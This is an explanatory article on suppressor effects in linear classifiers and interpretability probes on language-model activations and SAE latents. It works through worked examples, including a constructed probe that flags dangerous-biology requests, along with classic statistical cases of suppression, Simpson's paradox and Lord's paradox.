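# Suppressor effects in linear classifiers: what negative and large weights say about a probe

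## What does a weight in a linear classifier or probe mean?

A linear classifier sorts cases into two classes. It multiplies each measured property of a case by a fixed number, called a weight, adds up the products, and picks a class according to whether the total passes a cut-off. Researchers who study neural networks use small linear classifiers as probes to read some property of a text, such as whether a statement is true, from the numbers inside a language model. Some inputs, called suppressors, help a classifier by cancelling irrelevant variation in other inputs. They can get large weights even when they have no relation of their own to the class, so the largest weights do not always show what the classifier detects.

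Each measured property is a feature, and the number that multiplies it is its weight, or coefficient. The class that the classifier is supposed to predict is the label. With features x₁ to xₚ, weights w₁ to wₚ and a constant b, the score is

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₚxₚ + b

and the classifier compares it with a threshold. The threshold can always be zero, since b absorbs any other choice. Suppose a spam filter has a weight of 0.5 for each exclamation mark, 0.01 for each word and a constant of −3. An email with 5 exclamation marks and 210 words scores 2.5 + 2.1 − 3 = 1.6 and counts as spam. One with a single exclamation mark and 190 words scores −0.6 and does not.

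The literal meaning of a weight is the change in the score when its feature increases by one unit and every other feature stays fixed.

### Variance, covariance and scale

Four example emails have 1, 1, 5 and 5 exclamation marks and are 130, 190, 210 and 270 words long. The average number of exclamation marks is 3, so the emails deviate from it by −2, −2, 2 and 2. The variance is the average of the squared deviations, which is 4, and the standard deviation is its square root, 2. For length, the average is 200, the variance is 2,500 and the standard deviation is 50.

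Covariance measures whether two features vary together. To compute it, we multiply each email's two deviations and average the products, which gives (140 + 20 + 20 + 140) / 4 = 80. The result is positive because the longer emails also have more exclamation marks. Its size depends on the units, so measuring length in tens of words would change the 80 to 8. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations removes the units and gives the correlation, which always lies between −1 and 1 and here is 80 / (2 × 50) = 0.8.

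Standardising a feature means subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. The exclamation marks become −1, −1, 1, 1 and the lengths become −1.4, −0.2, 0.2, 1.4, so one unit of either feature is now one standard deviation. To compensate, each weight is multiplied by its feature's standard deviation, which gives 0.5 × 2 = 1 for exclamation marks and 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 for length. The exclamation-mark weight is now twice the length weight, rather than fifty times as large.

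*Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, a tutorial for the Python library scikit-learn, uses a linear model to predict the wages of 534 Americans surveyed in 1985. The largest raw weight in magnitude is −0.117, for not belonging to a union, and it is nearly four times the size of the weight for a year of age. But union membership is either 0 or 1, while ages range over decades. After each weight is multiplied by its feature's standard deviation, the largest weights are those for age, experience and education.

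### How a fitting method chooses the weights

Three methods account for most of the linear classifiers discussed here. Least squares codes the two classes as numbers, say 0 and 1, and picks the weights that make the squared gaps between score and code as small as possible in total. Logistic regression converts the score into a probability, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), and picks the weights under which the observed labels are most probable. Linear discriminant analysis assumes that both classes scatter around their averages in the same way, and computes the weights directly as

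w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average feature vectors of the two classes and Σ is the covariance matrix, the table of all variances and covariances within the classes. With two classes, least squares and discriminant analysis produce the same weights up to a common factor, so what holds for regression mostly carries over. In logistic regression the weight applies to the score and not to the probability: a one-unit rise in a feature with weight 1 takes a case from a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but a case already at 0.95 only to 0.98.

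None of these methods looks at features one by one. For least squares with two standardised features and a standardised outcome, Hoaglin (2016), in *Regressions are commonly misinterpreted*, gives a formula that makes the dependence plain:

w₁ = (r₁ − r₁₂r₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of the two features with the outcome, and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. If r₁ and r₂ are both 0.5 and the features are uncorrelated, the first weight is 0.5. If the features instead correlate at 0.8, the first weight drops to 0.28, even though the first feature's correlation with the outcome is still 0.5.

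A feature's weight depends on which other features are in the model. In Hoaglin's data on 22 foreign cars from 1978, when mass is the only predictor of fuel consumption, its coefficient is 0.0022 gallons per 100 miles for each pound. When engine displacement, which rises closely with mass, is added, the coefficient of mass falls to 0.0004, less than half its standard error. Hoaglin also gives an algebraic example. If 2x + 5t is a good fit, then so is −3x + 5(t + x), because the two expressions are equal. The weight of x is therefore 2 when the other feature is t, and −3 when the other feature is t + x.

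Holding every other feature fixed can also mean comparing cases that are rare in the data. In the wage model, the weight for age is negative and amounts to roughly 7% less pay per extra year, yet older people in the same data earn more. The weight describes how predicted pay differs between people of different ages with identical schooling and experience, and this survey has hardly any such people. In each of the five rows that the tutorial prints, age equals years of education plus years of experience plus six, and the averages over all 534 people fit the same equation to within a hundredth of a year.

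Hoaglin would drop the phrase "held fixed" and say that a weight describes how the outcome changes with a feature after adjusting for the accompanying linear changes in the other features. The weight is the slope of the outcome's remainder against the feature's remainder, where each remainder is what is left after predicting that variable from the other features. This description is better if the weight is meant to summarise data. For a finished classifier, "held fixed" is still exactly right about the score, as Hoaglin grants for predictions, but it shouldn't be read as a claim about observed cases.

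### Probes on raw activations and on SAE latents

A neural network processes its input in layers, and its activations are the numbers that the layers compute. A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and typically has thousands of activations per token at each layer. Many probes use activations from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

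*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, defines a probe as a classifier that learns to predict a property of the input from activations. A researcher runs labelled texts through the network, records the activations, reduces them to one vector per text (such as the last token's or the average over tokens) and fits a linear classifier to the vectors, without changing the network. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe of this kind that Bürger and colleagues built in 2024 to tell true statements from false ones. With some preprocessing, it reached 94% accuracy on clear-cut statements from the activations at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a small language model from Meta.

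*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) points out that most studies report a probe's accuracy and discard its weights. One reason may be that the weights of a probe on raw activations are hard to interpret. The coordinates of the residual stream have no names, so a weight of 0.7 on coordinate 1,204 can't be translated into words. Barez and colleagues explain that the coordinates lack names because no operation in the network singles out those axes, so one could rotate the whole coordinate system and preserve the computation.

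Individual neurons are better candidates for interpretation than the coordinates of the residual stream, because a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi quotes an October 2026 estimate by Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) in the model Qwen3-32B have one main role. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that such readings can guarantee a complete picture, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The estimate covers only neurons, so it is not evidence that the coordinates of the residual stream have meanings.

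Sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, offer a way around this. An SAE is a small auxiliary network that rewrites an activation vector x as a longer list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from the list. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, write the two steps as

z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc),  x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec

where σ is a function that keeps most entries at zero, and the matrices W and constants b come from training. Training pushes the rebuilt vector x̂ towards x while keeping few entries of z active. Each entry is an SAE latent. One SAE for Google's Gemma-2-9B, which Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, used for spam detection, has 16,384 latents, of which about 400 are active at a time.

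Latents also come without labels, but a person or another language model can usually describe one by reading the passages on which it is most active and identifying what they have in common. Liu and Deng warn that these descriptions are often superficial, and that even an accurate one covers only the contexts in which the latent appears. It doesn't explain how the network's computation changes when the latent goes up or down.

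Both kinds of probe multiply a weight vector by their input, which is x for a probe on raw activations and z, or part of it, for a probe on latents. Tyagi and Heimersheim kept the 1,024 latents whose averages differed most between the classes. Probes with this many features usually need a penalty on large weights to keep them from fitting chance patterns in the training set. Tyagi and Heimersheim used an L2 penalty, which shrinks all the weights, for probes on raw activations, and an L1 penalty, which sets many weights to exactly zero, for probes on latents.

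Switching from raw activations to latents does not reliably improve accuracy. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, 2024) used the same pair of penalties on probes for harmful prompts about biological weapons. In one comparison on Claude 3 Sonnet, latents did best on synthetic prompts, but raw activations did slightly better on a set labelled "human". *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites a broader evaluation in which latents did not consistently beat simple linear baselines. The advantage of latents is that a reader can attach a description to each weight and so begin to interpret it.

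### Three questions about a weight

People who point to a large weight tend to treat three separate questions as one. The easiest is whether the score depends on the feature, which the weight and the feature's standard deviation alone are enough to answer. The score depends on the feature if both are nonzero, and their product gives the size of a typical shift in the score.

A feature's marginal association is its association with the label when every other feature is ignored. We can measure it without fitting a classifier, by comparing the feature's average in the two classes or computing its correlation with the label. The weight doesn't measure this. For example, age in the wage model has a positive marginal association but a negative weight. A feature with no marginal association can also get a large weight.

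Then there is the question of whether the network itself uses the feature. A probe sits outside the network, and it can pick up information that, as Barez and colleagues note, is left over from earlier processing and plays no part in what follows. To find out, one has to intervene. In amnesic probing, for instance, researchers remove from each activation vector h its component along the probe's weight vector w,

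h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

and watch what the network does next. If its performance drops substantially, the removed information mattered. If nothing changes, the network may still hold a second copy somewhere, so a null result settles less than one might hope. Imperfect removal can also damage other information along the way.

The equivalent test for a latent is to set it to zero. Liu and Deng did this with latents whose SAE weights tied them to particular output words. In 88 to 100% of comparisons, the network's score for the word moved more than when they removed a matched latent without such a tie. This is evidence, obtained without a probe, that the network uses these latents. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) instead provides evidence that a probe can rely on features the network does not use for its output. It traced the internal features feeding the probe and those feeding the output.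 Removing the features that fed only the probe shifted the probe's score, apparently without flipping the output.

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) distinguishes two directions in activation space. One best separates true statements from false ones, and a classifier's weights estimate it. The other is the direction in which an activation vector must move for the network to treat a true statement as false. The two directions are the same if truth is uncorrelated with everything else the activations represent, but can differ otherwise.

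## How can a feature that says nothing about the label get a large weight?

In the simplest case, the classifier just subtracts one feature from another. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, imagine two sensors that record brain activity. The first picks up the signal that researchers want to detect, together with a strong disturbance such as the heartbeat. The second picks up only the heartbeat:

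x₁ = signal + distractor

x₂ = distractor

A distractor is variation that is unrelated to the label but present in a feature that carries the signal. If x₁ is the signal plus a distractor and x₂ is the distractor alone, then x₁ − x₂ equals the signal exactly, so the best linear classifier gives x₁ a weight of 1 and x₂ a weight of −1.

Suppose the signal is 1 in one experimental condition and 0 in the other, while the heartbeat swings between −5 and 5. A reading of 4 on the first sensor doesn't help much in identifying the condition, because it could be a signal of 1 plus a heartbeat of 3, or a signal of 0 plus a heartbeat of 4. A reading of 3 on the second sensor doesn't help by itself, because the heart beats the same way in both conditions. Subtracting the second reading from the first gives a signal of 4 − 3 = 1, which identifies the condition.

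According to Haufe and colleagues, nonzero weights on two sensors show only that the signal is present in at least one of them. Someone who took the size of a weight for the strength of the signal would wrongly conclude that both sensors record it equally well. The features can also be readings from one sensor at different times. To detect the brain's response to a stimulus, a classifier may subtract the activity before the stimulus from the activity after it. It then gives a large weight to the earlier reading, which contains no response.

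The two weights are equal in size only because both sensors record the heartbeat equally strongly. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, give a more general version:

x₁ = a₁ · signal + d₁ · distractor

x₂ = d₂ · distractor

The weights that recover the signal are 1/a₁ for x₁ and −d₁/(a₁d₂) for the suppressor, x₂, so the suppressor's weight is −d₁/d₂ times the weight on x₁. If the distractor is a tenth as strong in x₂ as in x₁, the weight on x₂ must be ten times as large in magnitude to cancel it.

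Wilming and colleagues give a medical example. A substance in the blood indicates a disease, but its normal level differs between men and women, who get the disease equally often. A classifier given the patient's sex can diagnose better by subtracting the normal level for that sex. A clinician who sees the weight for sex might wrongly conclude that one sex is at greater risk.

### A constructed example: a probe for dangerous biology

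Real features also contain noise that appears in no other feature, so cancellation is usually partial. In a constructed example, a probe on two SAE latents has to flag requests for help with dangerous biology. The first latent, x₁, responds to hazard wording, such as mentions of toxicity and lethal doses, but is also somewhat active on biology in general. The second, x₂, responds to biology as a topic. The harmless requests in the training set are also largely about biology, such as coursework or routine lab work, and on average x₂ is equally active in both classes.

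The features and the label are standardised. The hazard latent correlates with the label at r₁ = 0.5, the biology latent at r₂ = 0, and the two latents correlate with each other at r₁₂ = 0.6. Hoaglin's formula gives the first least-squares weight, and Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe (2008), in *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon*, give its mirror image for the second:

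w₂ = (r₂ − r₁₂r₁) / (1 − r₁₂²)

With the numbers of the example,

w₁ = (0.5 − 0.6 × 0) / (1 − 0.36) = 0.78

w₂ = (0 − 0.6 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.36) = −0.47

The negative sign of w₂ comes from its numerator. The biology latent rises with the hazard latent, and the hazard latent rises with danger. If these were the only relationships, the biology latent would correlate with danger at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The actual correlation is 0, and the negative weight accounts for the difference.

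The biology latent's weight of −0.47 can give two requests different scores even when the hazard latent is equally active on both, at 1.2 standard deviations above its average. In the first request, the biology latent is at its average of 0, and the score is 0.78 × 1.2 = 0.94. In the second, the biology latent is at 2. From the biology alone, we would expect a hazard reading of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so the reading is no evidence of danger. The score is 0.94 − 0.47 × 2 = 0.

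Adding the second latent also makes the model more accurate. Explained variance, the share of the label's variance that the model accounts for, is r₁w₁ + r₂w₂. It rises from 0.25 with the hazard latent alone to 0.5 × 0.78 = 0.39 with both. Tu and colleagues point out that the gain must come from the other feature, because the suppressor explains none of the label's variance. The hazard latent has a variance of 1, of which 0.25 is shared with the label, 0.36 is shared with biology and 0.39 is other noise. Subtracting the biology part leaves 0.64, and the label's share of that is 0.25 / 0.64 = 0.39.

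Although the biology latent has a large weight, the score has no covariance with it:

Cov(score, x₂) = w₁r₁₂ + w₂ = 0.78 × 0.6 − 0.47 = 0

If the biology latent rises by 1 and the hazard latent stays fixed, the score falls by 0.47. But across requests, the hazard latent rises by 0.6 on average when the biology latent rises by 1, which adds 0.47 to the score. The two effects cancel, so requests with a lot of biology score the same on average as requests with little. For the hazard latent, the same calculation gives 0.78 − 0.47 × 0.6 = 0.5, which is its correlation with the label. With unpenalised least squares, each feature's covariance with the score always equals its covariance with the label, and one method for finding the features that carry the signal is based on this equality.

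The biology latent is useful when combined with the hazard latent. Among requests with the same hazard reading, those with less biology are more likely to be dangerous, because biology explains less of the reading. After adjustment for the hazard latent, the correlation between the biology latent and the label is −0.43 rather than 0. *cc-Shapley* (2026) treats suppression as a case of collider bias. A collider is a variable with two or more causes, here the hazard latent, which responds to both danger and biology. The causes may be unrelated, but each becomes informative about the other once we know the collider's value.

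The closer the relation between the two latents, the larger both weights become. With the correlations to the label fixed at 0.5 and 0, the formulas give:

| Correlation between the latents | Weight of hazard latent | Weight of biology latent | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | −0.16 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.78 | −0.47 | 0.39 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | −1.11 | 0.69 |
| 0.866 | 2.00 | −1.73 | 1.00 |

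The last row is the noise-free case again, in which the hazard latent contains only signal and distractor, and the biology latent removes the distractor completely.

Suppression can occur even when the features aren't similar enough to make the fit unstable. The usual measure of that instability, the variance inflation factor, is 1 / (1 − r₁₂²), or 1.56 in the example, and statisticians tend to worry only when it is above 5 or 10. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) warns that this factor can't be used to detect suppression, because it doesn't measure how strongly each feature is related to the outcome.

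### From two features to many

The formulas for two features don't cover a probe with thousands of them, but the one for linear discriminant analysis, w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), does. Multiplying both sides by Σ gives

Σw = μ₊ − μ₋

which is one equation for each feature. The left side of the equation for feature j is the covariance of that feature with the score within the classes. The right side is the difference between the feature's averages in the two classes. For a classical suppressor this difference is zero, so its covariance with the score must be zero as well, however many features there are. Solving the equation for the suppressor's own weight gives

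wⱼ = −Cov(xⱼ, rest of the score) / Var(xⱼ)

where the rest of the score is the weighted sum of all the other features. The fraction, without its minus sign, is the slope of the rest of the score against the suppressor. The suppressor's weight is whatever number brings that slope to zero. In the biology example the rest of the score is 0.78x₁, its slope against x₂ is 0.78 × 0.6 = 0.47, and so the weight is −0.47.

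The weight can become very large if the suppressor varies little, because its variance is in the equation's denominator, or if many other features contain the same distractor, because their covariances with the suppressor add up.

### Why the weights turn away from noisy directions

In a second example, Haufe and colleagues give the suppressor a positive weight, and one larger than that of the feature with the signal. The average of (x₁, x₂) is (1.5, 0) in one class and (−1.5, 0) in the other, so the second feature has the same average in both. Within each class the features follow a normal distribution with the covariance matrix

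Σ = [1.02, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15]

The first feature has a variance of 1.02, the second a variance of 0.15, and their covariance is −0.30. The difference of means is (3, 0). Inverting the matrix gives

w = (1/0.063) · [0.15, 0.30; 0.30, 1.02] · (3, 0) = (7.14, 14.29)

which is proportional to (1, 2). The feature without any information about the class has twice the weight of the feature that has it all. Haufe and colleagues chose the covariances to produce this result, so the example is no guide to how often it happens. In their sample, x₁ alone correlates with the label at 0.83, x₂ alone at 0.04 (chance variation around zero), and the combined score at 0.92. From the stated distributions we can also work out the error rates of the best thresholds, which are about 7% for x₁ alone and 1% for the combination.

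On a scatter plot, each class forms an elongated ellipse that slopes gently down to the right, because x₁ and x₂ have a negative covariance. The noise has a variance of 1.11 along the ellipse's long axis and 0.057 along its short axis. The class averages both lie on the x₁ axis, which is 17 degrees from the long axis. The averages therefore differ in nearly the direction where the noise is greatest, which is the worst direction for telling the classes apart.

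The inverse covariance matrix corrects for this. It breaks the difference of means into one part along each axis of the ellipse and divides each part by the noise variance along that axis. The part along the long axis is 2.86, and dividing it by 1.11 leaves 2.57. The part along the short axis is 0.89, but dividing it by 0.057 raises it to about 15.8. The weight vector is the sum of the two divided parts, so it points almost along the short axis, at 81 degrees to the long one. With more features there are more axes (the eigenvectors of Σ), but the procedure is the same.

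Haufe and colleagues call such a weight vector a filter because it must amplify the signal and keep out the noise. The best direction for amplification alone would be the difference of means, which here gives x₂ no weight. Keeping out the noise requires a direction as perpendicular as possible to the strongest disturbances. The filter is a compromise between the two, so we can't tell from a single weight how much of it serves each purpose.

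In the score x₁ + 2x₂, the classes are still 3 units apart, exactly as in x₁ alone, since x₂ adds nothing to the difference. The variance within each class, however, falls from 1.02 to

1.02 + 4 × 0.15 + 4 × (−0.30) = 0.42

The suppressor brings in a variance of 0.60 of its own but removes 1.20 through the negative covariance.

### How large can a suppressor's weight become?

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) conclude from a general form of this example that a linear model can give "arbitrarily high weights" to features unrelated to the label. The suppressor's weight is −c·s₁/s₂ times the other feature's weight, where c is the correlation between the noise in the two features, s₁ is the standard deviation of the noise in the other feature, and s₂ is that of the noise in the suppressor. As s₂ shrinks, the magnitude of this ratio grows without limit.

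With only two features, a suppressor can have a larger weight than the informative feature only because the two are on different scales. In the example with weights 1 and 2, the suppressor is the second feature. Its standard deviation over both classes together is 0.39, against 1.81 for the first, so after standardisation its weight is only 0.43 times the other one. In general, when the suppressor is uncorrelated with the label (r₂ = 0), the formulas for two standardised features give w₂ = −r₁₂w₁. A correlation is never larger than 1 in magnitude, so the suppressor's standardised weight is never larger in magnitude than the informative feature's.

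With more features this limit disappears. Suppose the probe for dangerous biology has four hazard latents instead of one. Each correlates with the label at 0.5 and with the biology latent at 0.6, and the rest of their variation is independent. Least squares then gives each hazard latent a weight of 0.36 and the biology latent a weight of −0.86. The biology latent cancels the same distractor in all four, so its weight is −0.6 times the sum of theirs. Even with two hazard latents it has the largest weight, at −0.67 against 0.56 for each of the others. All the features are standardised, so differences in units don't explain its larger weight.

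Other kinds of preprocessing don't necessarily remove the suppressor either. Whitening, for instance, transforms the features so they no longer correlate. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) analyses a two-feature problem like Haufe's and finds that the suppressor keeps a nonzero weight after whitening based on eigenvectors.

A penalty on large weights reduces the effect. With an L2 penalty of strength λ, the formula becomes w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), where I is the identity matrix. This adds λ to the noise variance along every axis, which matters most where the variance is small. With λ = 1, the suppressor's weight in the (1, 2) example falls from twice that of x₁ to 0.26 times. But the probe also loses most of the suppressor's benefit, and the score's correlation with the label drops from 0.92 to 0.85.

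In practice, people choose the penalty that predicts best on held-out data, and it may be too weak to remove suppressors. Haufe and colleagues simulated 64 sensors on a grid, with a distractor that overlapped with the signal in one corner and appeared without it in another. They fitted logistic regressions with no penalty, an L1 penalty and an L2 penalty, tuning the penalties by cross-validation. All three gave large weights to the corner that contained only the distractor. These weights were very stable across 100 simulated data sets, so a significance test would have confirmed that they differ from zero. They did not come from overfitting, and more data would not have removed them.

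### When to expect a negative weight

A classical suppressor's weight has the opposite sign to its within-class covariance with the rest of the score. If there is one informative feature and its weight is positive, the suppressor's weight is negative when the distractor moves both features in the same direction and positive when it moves them in opposite directions.

In the (1, 2) example, the covariance is negative, so the weight is positive. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues give an even shorter example, x₁ = y − x₂, where y is the label and x₂ is unrelated to it. Adding the two features recovers the label, so both weights are 1. The biology probe could also have a positive suppressor. Suppose we replaced its biology latent with a small-talk latent, which is more active the less biology a request contains. If this latent correlated with the hazard latent at −0.6 and with the label at 0, its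 weight would be +0.47. Someone reading the weights might then think the probe treats small talk as a sign of danger.

The rule refers to the rest of the score because informative features can also have negative weights. For example, a latent for classroom wording might have a negative weight because it is evidence that a request is harmless, but it might also be somewhat active on biology in general. Correcting for that would require a positive weight on the biology latent, while correcting the hazard latent requires a negative one. The fitted weight combines the two corrections and may end up close to zero, even though the distractor is present in both latents.

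So we should expect a suppressor to have a negative weight when most informative features have positive weights and the distractor affects them in the same direction as the suppressor. This is plausible for a probe that detects whether something is present from SAE latents, since latents are normally zero or positive and a shared topic tends to raise them together. We can't expect the same for the raw coordinates of an activation vector, because the sign of each coordinate is arbitrary and flipping it flips the sign of its weight.

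Many measurements of people also rise together. In an example from Tu and colleagues, heavier adults tend to have higher blood pressure and to have been heavier babies. If birth weight had no correlation with blood pressure, a regression of blood pressure on birth weight and current weight would still give birth weight a negative coefficient. It would be −0.36 with the correlations in their simulated data, which are 0.50 between current weight and blood pressure and 0.52 between the two body weights. This matters because many studies found a link between low birth weight and high blood pressure only after adjusting for current body size. Some medical researchers have taken the link as evidence that poor growth before birth does lasting harm, while others dispute that the adjustment is justified.

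The idea of a suppressor comes from research on predicting how people will do in jobs, at school or in marriage, which was the subject of Horst's *The prediction of personal adjustment* (1941). According to *Suppressor Variables in Social Work Research* (Pandey and Elliott, 2010), Horst distinguished "prediction variables", which correlate appreciably with the outcome, from "suppression variables", which hardly correlate with the outcome but correlate substantially with the prediction variables. Horst expected prediction variables to have positive weights and suppression variables to have negative ones. Mendershausen had described much the same thing two years earlier as "clearing variates", but Horst's term lasted.

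In Horst's best-known illustration, from 1966, pilots' verbal ability had almost no correlation with their navigation skill, but it did correlate with their technical ability, which predicted that skill. Adding verbal ability to the regression improved the prediction considerably, and its weight was negative. Presumably verbal ability also raised scores on the tests of technical ability, and the negative weight subtracted that effect.

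Pandey and Elliott also describe a case outside ability testing. In a 2003 study of administrators at educational institutions, Walker found that level of education correlated with salary at about 0.01, yet had a significant negative weight in the regression. Adding it raised the explained variance from 0.22 to 0.36 at private institutions, but only from 0.26 to 0.28 at public ones, where its correlation with salary was just as close to zero.

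Verbal ability is not always a suppressor. *The Role of General and Specific Cognitive Abilities in Predicting Performance*, a more recent analysis of aviation personnel, again found almost no correlation between verbal ability and pilots' performance (−0.01), while the other abilities had correlations of 0.11 to 0.32. But for navigators, the correlation for verbal ability was 0.13, so it could be a classical suppressor in a model for pilots and still carry some signal of its own in a model for navigators.

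## How can a suppressor be told from an ordinary negative predictor?

Few features in real data have exactly zero correlation with the label, so statisticians recognise two types of suppression besides the classical one. In both, the suppressor has some correlation with the label. *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* (Nickerson and Brown, 2019) defines all three types with the two-feature formula.

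The probe for dangerous biology can illustrate them. The hazard latent still correlates with danger at 0.5 and with the biology latent at 0.6. Only the biology latent's own correlation with danger changes from row to row:

| Biology latent's correlation with danger | Weight of hazard latent | Weight of biology latent | Explained variance | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.27 | redundancy |
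| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | boundary |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | −0.31 | 0.31 | negative suppression |
| 0 | 0.78 | −0.47 | 0.39 | classical suppression |
| −0.2 | 0.97 | −0.78 | 0.64 | reciprocal suppression |

Redundancy is the usual situation. The two latents partly repeat each other, so each gets a weight smaller than its correlation with the label.

In negative suppression, the weight has the opposite sign to the marginal association. Dangerous requests contain slightly more biology than harmless ones, and yet more biology lowers the score. This happens when the biology latent's correlation with danger is positive but below the 0.3 that its relation to the hazard latent would lead us to expect. In general, the weaker of two features changes sign if

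r₁₂ > r_weak / r_strong

where all three correlations are positive. Birth weight in the data that Tu and colleagues simulated is such a case. Its correlation with blood pressure is not zero but 0.11, and its weight beside current weight is −0.21. Nickerson and Brown point out that Tu and colleagues explained this as classical suppression when it is really the negative type.

In reciprocal suppression, each weight has the same sign as its feature's marginal correlation with the outcome but is larger in magnitude. Suppose harmless requests contain more biology than dangerous ones. A lack of biology is then evidence of danger, but it is hard to see from either latent alone, because biology also raises the hazard latent's reading. Of the biology latent's weight of −0.78, −0.2 / 0.64 = −0.31 comes from its own correlation with danger, and −0.3 / 0.64 = −0.47 comes from correcting the hazard latent.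 Knowlden (2014), in *Role of Suppressor Variables in Primary Prevention Obesity Research*, instead describes this type as two features that both correlate positively with the outcome but negatively with each other. The two descriptions are equivalent, because reversing the sign of one feature turns one into the other.

### Real evidence and near-duplicates

A latent may have a negative weight simply because it is negatively correlated with the label. Suppose the latent for classroom wording correlates with danger at −0.3 and with the hazard latent at 0. Its weight is then also −0.3, and we can interpret it directly: classroom wording is associated with less danger.

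Near-duplicate features can also produce a negative weight. Suppose the probe has two hazard latents that correlate with each other at 0.97, and with danger at 0.50 and 0.47. The formula gives them weights of 0.75 and −0.25. Swapping their correlations with danger would swap the weights, so a difference of 0.03, which could easily be chance, determines which latent looks like evidence of harmlessness.

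The variance inflation factor measures this sensitivity. It is how many times larger the sampling variance of a feature's weight is because the feature is correlated with the others. For two features, the factor is 1 / (1 − r₁₂²). With more than two, r₁₂² is replaced by the share of the feature's variance that all the others explain. For the two hazard latents the factor is 1 / (1 − 0.97²) = 16.9, so the standard errors of their weights are about four times as large as they would be without the correlation. With 200 training texts, the weight of −0.25 has a standard error of about 0.25. The biology latent has a factor of only 1.56, and its weight of −0.47 has a standard error of about 0.07.

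### Confounding and Simpson's paradox

A confounded feature has a misleading marginal association with the label because a third variable influences both. Nickerson and Brown illustrate this with a well-known comparison of two operations for kidney stones, with 350 patients each. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a less invasive procedure in 83%. But open surgery did better for both large stones (73% against 69%) and small ones (93% against 87%). Its overall rate was lower because surgeons had used it for 263 of the 343 patients with large stones, which are harder to treat.

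This is Simpson's paradox, in which an association in the whole data set disappears or reverses in every subgroup. The reversal also appears in a regression. The less invasive procedure has a correlation of 0.06 with success, but its standardised weight, calculated from the patient counts, is −0.07 once stone size is in the model. (Nickerson and Brown print −0.23, which doesn't fit their own formula.) The correlation between procedure and stone size is 0.52, well above the 0.30 (0.06 / 0.20) at which the sign changes, so the arithmetic is the same as in negative suppression.

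The procedure's negative weight is a better guide to its effect than the positive correlation, because the weight comes from comparing patients with similar stones. But the biology latent's negative weight doesn't indicate whether biology makes a request less dangerous.

Tu and colleagues claimed that suppression, Simpson's paradox and Lord's paradox are all one phenomenon, which they called the reversal paradox. Nickerson and Brown partly agree. They show that, for tables with three yes-or-no variables, the reversal in Simpson's paradox is equivalent to negative suppression. Simpson's original 1951 example had no reversal and corresponds instead to classical suppression, where an association is zero overall and appears only after adjustment. Half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients died, but the treated died slightly less often among both men (38% against 43%) and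 women (56% against 60%).

Lord's paradox can occur without suppression. Suppose a university weighs its students in September and again in June. An analyst who compares the average weight gained by men and women finds no difference. An analyst who predicts June weight from sex and September weight finds that men are heavier in June than women who had the same September weight. Both analyses use the same three variables, but comparing gains fixes the coefficient on September weight at 1, whereas the regression estimates it. Nickerson and Brown constructed an example with ten cases in two groups, where the average gain is zero in both groups and the adjusted difference between them is 20 units. (Their text reverses the two results.) The correlations in the example are 0.82, 0.94 and 0.96, which do not meet the conditions for any of the three types of suppression.

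Gilthorpe and Tu (2020), two of the three original authors, replied in *Response to*. They praised the algebra and conceded that Lord's paradox can differ analytically, though not in every example, but maintained that all three raise the same question of whether the adjustment is valid. Arah (2008), in *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox, Lord's paradox*, had already described them as a problem of when to adjust, which statistical criteria can't settle. The correction is right about the mathematics, but the reply also has a point, because the kidney-stone and biology examples have the same algebra and only knowledge of how the data arose justifies reading their weights differently.

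### The causal account and the competing definitions

*cc-Shapley* illustrates the causal structure behind suppression with a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The test result follows

glucose = 85 + 0.4 · carbohydrates + 40 · diabetes + noise

where diabetes is 1 or 0. A reading of 125 fits a healthy patient who ate 100 grams of carbohydrates, and equally a diabetic patient who ate none. Among patients with the same reading, those who ate more are therefore less likely to have diabetes. A linear classifier gives carbohydrates a weight −0.4 times that of glucose, but it would be absurd to conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

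Glucose is a collider here because both diabetes and breakfast influence it, and adjusting for a collider creates a misleading association. Stone size is a common cause of the choice of operation and the result, so adjusting for it removes a misleading association. We can't tell from three correlations which structure produced them.

*cc-Shapley* treats a feature as a suppressor if a path containing a collider connects the feature to the label, even if the feature is also informative by itself. According to the paper, earlier definitions all differ, some contradict each other, and others make sense only for linear models.

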